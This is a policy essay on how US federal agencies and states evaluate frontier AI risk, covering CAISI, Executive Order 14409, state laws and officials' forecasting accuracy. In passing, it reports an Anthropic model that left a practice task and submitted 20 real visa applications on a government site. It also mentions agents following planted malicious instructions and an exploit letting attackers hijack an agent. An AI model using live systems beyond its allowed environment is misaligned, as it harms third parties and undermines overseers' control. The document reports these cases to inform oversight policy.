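Federal testers also have trouble getting the evidence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, examines OpenAI's proposals. Khan calls classified intelligence and weapons expertise "real government assets", but writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them on AI models "do not currently exist in usable form". She thinks getting the intelligence to the right people may prove much harder than collecting it.

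OpenAI's own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), supports her. It lists classified access among Washington's unique strengths, but it also asks Congress to make sure that CAISI, the civilian body that tests frontier models, gets classified computers and data from the security agencies. So at least part of the federal advantage was something OpenAI hoped the government would build.

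#### Do people with access judge better?

If two people have the same skills and one has also read the intelligence reports, it makes sense to trust that person more. But national security experts and state legislators have different skills, and which group judges better depends on the danger. A nuclear weapons designer is plainly a better judge than a state senator of whether a model could help build a bomb. A researcher who studies AI models would be a better judge than either of whether a model would evade its developer's control, even without a security clearance.

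Loss of control is also the danger that government files are likely to help least with. Khan notes that the field has no accepted way to measure it. She adds that the government lacks the model access, advanced methods and developers' staff that a good evaluation needs, though she thinks it could acquire them.

Serving officials can rarely argue in public, so most of the available opinions come from former officials and private specialists. Not all of them side with the federal government. Wiener pointed out that John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, who had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defense at the Pentagon, both supported SB 1047. Their support isn't evidence that current intelligence favored the bill, because officials usually lose access to intelligence when they leave.

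In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organized an open letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that models in this class were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but "not uniquely good". In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Anthropic had also trained Fable to refuse offensive cybersecurity requests and screened users' prompts for malicious ones.

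Stamos works for an AI security startup, which might benefit from access to better models. The government may also have known something he didn't. Outsiders could not tell whether it did, and in general they may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one when the evidence is secret. The two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). They could have returned because the order was a mistake, or because it was sound and prompted a repair.

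Federal officials are not a unified group of experts either. In May, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should be in charge of the most powerful models. President Trump can see any classified report he asks for, but in September he called fears about AI a "hoax". Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had found two models dangerous enough to restrict.

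#### Should the best judges decide?

OpenAI does not think national security experts should have the final say on releasing models. Under its June plan, CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would decide, and they could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan leaves the pace of AI development to "democratic processes". Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

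People can consistently want federal experts to advise and companies to decide, but they then can't argue against state laws on the grounds that the best judges should decide, because they have given up that premise. A California legislator could take the same experts' advice and pass a law.

Giving security agencies the final say also carries risks. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are "very real" and expects governments to take more control over AI, but warns that if the public trusts them blindly, frontier AI could end up with the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". An agency that breaks into foreign networks also has its own reasons to want a model that is good at hacking, which could affect its advice on who else should have one.

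### Five different tasks

The argument gets much of its appeal from treating "judging AI risk" as one job. It is easier to assess when divided into tasks:

| Task | What it mainly takes | How much a clearance helps |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do | Access to the model, good tests, experts on weapons and hacking | A lot for nuclear weapons, less for cyberattacks, little for loss of control |
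| Knowing what adversaries intend | Intelligence on foreign governments and terrorist groups | A great deal |
| Deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit | Sound estimates, and the authority to choose for other people | Only by improving the estimates |
| Writing the rules | Legal drafting, knowledge of the industry, technical advice | Little |
| Enforcing the rules | Investigators, legal powers, courts | Little |

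Suppose a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. Federal hackers with security clearances could compare it with the best tools they know of, including secret ones. An intelligence agency might also know that a foreign group is preparing to attack American hospitals. Both the comparison and the threat would matter a great deal in deciding whether the developer should release the model, and a state legislator would probably know about neither.

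They still don't settle the decision. The hospitals' own security staff could use the model to find and repair the flaws before the attack. Someone has to choose between protecting hospitals from attackers who might use the model and giving defenders an early start, and that choice depends partly on how much weight to give different people's losses.

Security expertise gives officials no obvious advantage in writing rules. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and left the details to the federal cybersecurity agency. Khan writes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois have written their own definitions into statute, though these are narrow and nobody yet knows how well they work.

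Secrecy can make enforcement harder. California's attorney general needs documents and witnesses that a judge can examine, and a prosecutor who relies on classified reports may have to choose between revealing them and dropping the claim. If a company breaks a promise in its published framework, the best evidence is likely to be its own emails and test records, which prosecutors can get with an ordinary subpoena.

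### How much risk to accept

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner's classic paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that we should demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

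The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Let *p* be the probability that releasing it now, instead of after three more months of safety work, leads to a catastrophe. Let *L* be the loss from that catastrophe and *B* the benefit of the earlier release. Releasing it now is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is less than *B*/*L*.

Suppose two officials both put the benefit at 2 units and accept the specialists' estimate that *p* is 0.1 percent. One counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, so her expected loss is 1 unit and she favors release. The other gives more weight to deaths and survivors' distress and counts it as 5,000 units, so his expected loss is 5 units and he would wait. They agree on every fact about the model but disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be, so no classified document could show which of them is right.

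One objection is that specialists need not make this choice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. For AI, cleared specialists would estimate *p* and elected politicians would decide what to do. This division of labor is sensible, but Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) why it cannot be perfectly clean. Her main example was research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed, so even the raw count of tumors can reflect a view about which error is worse.

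AI testers have to judge borderline cases. If a model completes nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack and then stops, a tester has to decide whether to record a failure, try again or give it a hint. Recording a failure may let a dangerous model through, while allowing retries or hints may delay a harmless one. The officials who set the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 make a larger choice of this kind, since a lower threshold brings more models under federal review. If the tests are secret, only people with access to them can challenge such choices.

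The specialists can fairly reply that uninformed value judgments go wrong too, and that a legislator with admirable values can do a lot of harm if he badly misjudges the danger. If the official who counts the catastrophe as 5,000 units never hears the specialists' estimate and guesses that *p* is 0.01 percent, he expects a loss of only half a unit and releases the model, though by his own values he should have waited. Or suppose secret intelligence about a planned attack raises the estimate to 0.3 percent. His colleague's expected loss is then 3 units, and she would also want to wait, but only if someone tells her.

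This reply shows that whoever decides needs the best available estimates, but not that the people who make the estimates should also decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for a year of faster medical research. They have no special knowledge of that, and their jobs may bias them, since the public is more likely to blame a security official for an attack than for a cure that arrives late. It is usually better to give elected officials the estimates and as much of the evidence as secrecy allows.

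### Legislators on both sides

The members of Congress who would write any federal statute are legislators too. Lofgren and Eshoo relied on hearings, outside experts and their staff, and did not claim to have tested models themselves. Wiener described a similar process in his reply, with nearly a year of consultation that included startups, academics and national security experts. Congress does have the advantages of a larger staff and access to secret evidence. But both sides in 2024 argued almost entirely from public sources and still reached opposite conclusions.

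States can hire experts too. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after vetoing SB 1047, with leaders from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. New York is setting up an office for frontier AI, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. The best objection is Kwon's warning about scarce talent. If ten states each wanted a team able to test models for biological weapons risks, they would struggle to fill the posts and might take people from CAISI. A state that only reads companies' reports needs far fewer experts.

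Current state laws leave testing and the release decision to the developer, so legislators don't have to assess any model themselves. To pass SB 53, California's legislature only had to judge that catastrophe was plausible enough to justify some paperwork and a duty to report incidents. That takes much less expertise than judging whether a particular model could help someone make a nerve agent. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good federal standard. If Congress copied it, federal legislators would need no more secret evidence than California's did.

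Lehane's phrase "national security decisions on behalf of the whole country" therefore fits the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 better than anything in the three state acts. It would fit a state law that set up its own weapons tests or blocked releases, and his argument against such a law would be strong. A state agency might approve a model without knowing that a foreign group was waiting for that capability, or block one that the military urgently needed for defense.

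State officials will still sometimes receive evidence they can't fully interpret. If a company reports to California that thieves have copied a model's weights, the Office of Emergency Services may treat the theft as an ordinary burglary, while the FBI would recognize the methods of a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, so an analyst with a clearance can check for foreign involvement.

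## What can federal testers examine that a state cannot?

Federal testers can compare a model's answers with nuclear weapons data and intelligence reports, which no state agency can demand. The leading developers also let them test some models before release. None of the three state laws gives officials a right to test a model. But federal testers depend on the companies' consent for most of what they examine. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no federal law or regulation requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. California already requires incident reports, and New York and Illinois will from January.

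### The Commerce Department's testing center

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on September 29, 2026 he ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term in official communications, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

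CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under them, NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for making the tests public. CAISI has since reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

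Early access can be useful without any secret information. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI's testers try ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new security flaws and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within a business day. Skilled hackers working for California could also have found the flaws if OpenAI had given them the same access.

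In its best-known public evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a state university could have run the same tests.

More recently CAISI has published less about individual models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), from November, reports that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. The quoted claim is too broad if it means all of CAISI's work. In October the center helped write public guidance on AI incidents and a chemistry test. NIST posted *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating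 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on November 24 to request comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. CAISI still publishes methods, but outsiders now learn much less about what it finds when it applies them.

CAISI is also small and has had trouble keeping a leader. The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Delo gives figures of $15 million for CAISI and almost $90 million for the British body. CAISI hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also runs the center.

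Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice political interference while the results stay unpublished.

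### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The classified part of the federal scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models' ability to hack. The scheme has four steps:

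1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests, and the NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.
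4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about who classifies individual models. Read literally, it has the NSA's director set only the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as also giving the director the final say on each model, and the order assigns that job to nobody else.

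The 30 days come before the first release to outside partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to banks and hospitals on March 1, 2027, and to everyone else on April 1. Government testers could start on January 30. They would have the model to themselves for a month, and the banks and hospitals would then have another month to repair their systems before the public, including criminals, got it.

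An earlier draft had a 90-day period. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other preparations and release on schedule. He also wrote that the scheme was meant for models with a real jump in hacking ability, not for every new version. Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests, but it may be too short if testers find something strange on day 25 and need to work out its cause.

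The order's section on frontier models cannot be used to justify a licensing requirement, and developers may decline to take part, but they cannot opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA can test any model against its benchmark, and that the developer may never learn the result because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". If a developer refuses access, the NSA would normally have to wait to test the model until it is on sale, when a warning is less useful.

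The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry find and check software flaws and distribute repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). States are mainly beneficiaries here. Trump told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing money, so it is unclear who will pay for these services.

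### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told reporters that they had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have come out since.

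So the main outline of who does what has to come from the order itself. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies they consult. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. On paper, then, the intelligence agencies won the dispute with Commerce over cyber testing that Zvi Mowshowitz described in May.

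The Commerce Department still has a substantial role. CAISI keeps its agreements with developers, which cover more than hacking, and it also works on chemistry and the control of AI agents. Commerce ordered the June cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined a White House discussion of pre-release testing in November.

A presidential memorandum of June 5 added a third channel. According to Axios, it told national security agencies to set up a partnership with frontier AI companies by October, in which they would share intelligence about threats and work together to find weaknesses in models by attacking them. CAISI, the NSA and this partnership could then all be testing the same model. The overlap may catch errors that one team would miss, but it also takes up the time of scarce specialists, a problem OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned would arise if states set up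 their own teams.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The force coordinates policy and does not test models.

Its first case came from Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

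The Force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately. It then held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Michael is designing a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The President's science advisers will write a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use dangers, and on the control of models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

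Two days later Clayton said the government should be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. By November it was trying a softer approach. At a White House meeting, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage companies to report more of them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

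The softer approach may well bring in more reports, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to say as little as it can. But California's attorney general can still sue a company under state law. The Force cannot decide what happens to state claims, so Congress would have to do so if it wanted one reporting system that companies trusted.

The Force also oversees, at least informally, the accord that six technology companies signed in September. On December 3 its members met the signatories, who agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so the voluntary scheme could produce the first audits. But nobody can sue a company that misses the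 deadlines, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the public will see the auditors' reports.

#### What the agencies want companies to report

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent compromises its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the main exclusion is for actions an attacker tricked the agent into taking, which the agencies treat as instructed. The guidance also covers near misses.

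This definition is much broader than the one in the three state laws. Anthropic's visa applications would probably count, since the model left a practice environment and used a live government system. They would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, because nobody was hurt and Hoefer describes no deception by the model to escape Anthropic's controls. The attack on Hugging Face would also count, without the argument over injuries and deception that it raises under SB 53.

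But companies report to the federal government voluntarily. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies ask companies to send information on control incidents to both CAISI and the NSA, and to tell the public early where appropriate. States could adopt the federal definition and require companies to report, which would probably give officials better information than either arrangement does now, though they would also have many more reports to read.

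### Which dangers need secret evidence

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out, unless the government has declassified it.

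In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The courts therefore never settled whether the government can treat a citizen's own reasoning as secret.

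An AI model can piece information together much as Morland did. If it suggests a change to a flawed bomb design, neither the developer's engineers nor a state auditor is allowed to look up whether the change would work. A weapons designer at a national laboratory would know, but might be unable to explain the result to them without revealing a secret.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American arsenal, found a partial way around this. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could see, and the company used it to build a filter for conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in early tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real users will be less predictable. The method suggests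 that a state could benefit from secret knowledge without holding it. Federal experts could tell the state whether a model had passed or failed without revealing why, but the state would have to trust their judgment.

Testers can do a lot in the open to assess chemical weapons risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test Scale AI made with CAISI. It has 600 questions on topics such as synthesizing molecules, where the same process could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

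The results need some caution because the test measures models' knowledge more directly than what a novice could do with it. But the test doesn't seem to require a security clearance. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, and could still publish the method and the scores. A California laboratory with good chemists could do similar work.

Biology is probably closer to chemistry than to nuclear weapons in this respect, since much of the relevant science is published in journals. Testers still have good reason to keep their most dangerous questions confidential. To test hacking ability, they can build practice networks and plant flaws in ordinary software. With secret evidence, they can also check more specific things, such as whether a model has rediscovered a flaw that the NSA already knows about.

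Testing for loss of control depends less on classified government evidence, and more on evidence from companies, than testing for the other risks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch it, the tester needs the record of every step, which belongs to the developer. A state could require the developer to hand over that record as easily as Congress could.

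### Who may read classified material

Members of Congress have access through their office, but only to information they need for their work, and the agencies often limit the most sensitive briefings to the intelligence committees or a few leaders. Representative Lori Trahan could ask for a briefing on the NSA's threshold while she revises the FRONTIER Act, but she might not get one.

President Obama's Executive Order 13549, issued in 2010, lets governors see classified information without a background investigation. A governor must first sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not delegate this access. Any other state official needs a clearance sponsored by a federal agency, normally no higher than Secret, the middle of three levels. The agency can approve Top Secret access case by case if the official has a clear need for it. A state may generally store classified documents only up to the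 Secret level, unless a federal agency runs the room.

Holding office does not by itself give state legislators access. The order's definition of state personnel is broad enough to include elected officials, so a federal agency could sponsor, say, the chair of a state senate technology committee, but it has no duty to do so.

If the NSA warned Governor Newsom in confidence about a particular kind of model just before he had to sign or veto a frontier AI bill, he could act on the warning but could not tell the legislators who wrote the bill why. If he vetoed it, they would have to guess what to change. This is an awkward way to make law, though governors already work under the same constraint when they get warnings about terrorism.

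Nuclear designs are even harder for a state to examine. A governor's exemption from background investigations probably does not extend to Restricted Data, which includes these designs, because the Atomic Energy Act has its own rules on such investigations and a president cannot waive a statute by executive order.

### Objections to the federal scheme

Critics object that the NSA both sets the cyber threshold and applies it. The agency has an interest in having good hacking tools and might want credit for finding a danger, and nobody independent checks its work. Defenders can answer that few other agencies know enough about advanced hacking to do the job, and that the director must consult several officials outside the NSA, though consultation does not let those officials overrule the director. A second team with security clearances, perhaps at CAISI, could repeat some of the tests and tell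 Congress where it disagreed. The expense would be small compared with the harm a mistake could cause.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain these decisions publicly but were not doing so.

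The usual argument for secrecy, that publishing a test ruins it, applies to the questions but not to the framework's procedures. Competitors could safely know how the government picks trusted partners, how long a review takes and whether a developer can appeal, and attackers would learn nothing from this information. It would also be fairly safe to publish how many models were tested and how many crossed the threshold. DualChem is a good precedent because its questions are secret and its scores are public.

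The order's focus on hacking leaves out biological weapons, nuclear weapons and loss of control. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, acknowledges this focus but thinks the order starts to build institutions that the government will need as models improve. Starting with hacking makes some sense, because Mythos made it the urgent problem in the spring of 2026 and the results are easier to score, since an attack either gets into a system or doesn't. The science advisers' report may widen the scope next year. For now, CAISI does most of the federal work on the other dangers, with a small budget.

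The federal scheme also depends on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. A new president could also cancel the scheme on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Supporters can reply that companies have reasons to cooperate, including government contracts and the wish to avoid stricter laws, and that a voluntary scheme could start within months, while Congress was still arguing.

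Others think the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the Tom's Hardware article that quotes him, notes that the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

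Both complaints, that the government has too little power over developers and that it has too much, stem from the lack of a statute. Without one, developers have no duty to submit models, officials have no clear standard they must follow, and the order gives developers no ordinary right of appeal. SB 53 requires far less of developers, but a company accused of breaking it can read the rule and argue about it before a judge.

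### What the states can use instead

State officials see a different part of the evidence:

| Evidence | Federal agencies | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | If the developer agrees | No right to test them |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Emails and test logs after suspected lawbreaking | By subpoena | By subpoena |
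| Intelligence about attackers | Yes, for cleared staff who need it | Only what federal agencies share |
| Nuclear weapons designs | Yes, for cleared staff who need them | No ordinary access |

In California, a report about a deceptive AI model goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes. The office also houses the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which handles threats to computer networks. The state takes part in the national network of fusion centers, where state police and federal analysts share intelligence and some state staff have clearances. The office therefore has people to call if a developer reports the theft of a model's weights. It is unclear whether any of them can interpret a log of an AI agent's behavior, and SB 53 does not create a team of model testers for them.

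The attorney general's office is stronger once something has gone wrong. It has experienced lawyers, can subpoena documents, and can hire technical experts for a case. In the Hugging Face case, it went from a subpoena to a lawsuit in about two months. But lawyers usually get involved after the damage is done, while a test before release is meant to prevent it.

New York put its new office in its Department of Financial Services. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its staff already know how to chase late reports and examine a company's controls. The department has much less reason to employ people who understand how a model might copy its own weights, and it will compete for them with CAISI, the NSA and the developers, who pay far more.

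None of the three acts sets up a testing laboratory. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster where university researchers could run safety tests on large models if legislators fund it. To test a company's unreleased model, the state would still need the developer's agreement or a new law.

California's SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would also have private bodies, called independent verification organizations, assess AI systems with the state's approval. An early version offered certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injuries. That would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified and to look for the most lenient organization. Illinois tries to limit the same problem by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit.

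AB 1405 deals with something simpler, a public register of AI auditors. A register helps developers and regulators find out who claims to audit AI and trace bad auditors from one job to the next, but it does not show that the listed auditors are competent. The state could add qualifications once it knows what a competent audit looks like.

Private assessors could do useful work on chemical risks and loss of control if developers give them models and complete logs. They might do it better than a small state office, since they can pay more and work for several states at once. For nuclear weapons, a firm could hire a retired designer from a national laboratory, but the designer could not lawfully disclose Restricted Data to colleagues without clearances or include it in a report to the state. California would have to ask the Energy Department to test models for nuclear weapons risks, and the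 department could refuse.

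## How accurate are security experts and legislators when they judge uncertain risks?

Secret evidence is useful only if the people who read it judge it well. Researchers have tested the judgment of security officials and political experts many times, mostly on wars, elections and other foreign affairs. They have hardly tested state legislators, and no published study appears to have asked both groups the same questions about risk and scored the answers.

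### Calibration

People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an official calls each of ten claims 90 percent likely. If nine turn out to be true, she is well calibrated. If only six do, she is overconfident. If she had called each claim 60 percent likely and nine were true, she would be underconfident.

Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it is false. An official who gives 90 percent forecasts for ten claims averages 0.09 if nine are true and 0.33 if six are true. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so an overconfident expert can score worse than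 someone who gives every claim even odds.

A useful forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

### Two thousand officials

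The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman ran the largest public test of how well security officials judge uncertainty (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending one of four advanced military education programs, including the U.S. National War College. Each survey asked them to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgments in all.

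Statements that the officials called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. They generally gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge.

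The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. An official who is asked only whether a new model could help terrorists may therefore overestimate the chance that it could. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once, which here would include the possibility that the model adds nothing to what terrorists can already find online.

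Security work did not seem to make officials less prone to these errors. The 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence were somewhat more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

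The main limitation is that these were quick answers to a survey. An intelligence agency would spend far longer on a real decision, and its specialists would work on subjects they knew. Friedman argues that first impressions still matter because they influence later analysis and because officials often have to decide in a hurry.

### Fifteen analysts in Ottawa

Real intelligence reports can be much more accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One forecast was a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

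The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were somewhat underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes improved the analysts' calibration by making the forecasts more extreme, for example turning 75 percent into 90 percent.

Some forecasts were too vague to score. Outside experts could not clearly determine the outcome of about a fifth of those with numbers, and about 16 percent of all unconditional forecasts had no number. When Mandel and Barnes used rough substitute values to include each of these groups, the score stayed below 0.10. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

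### Why the results differ

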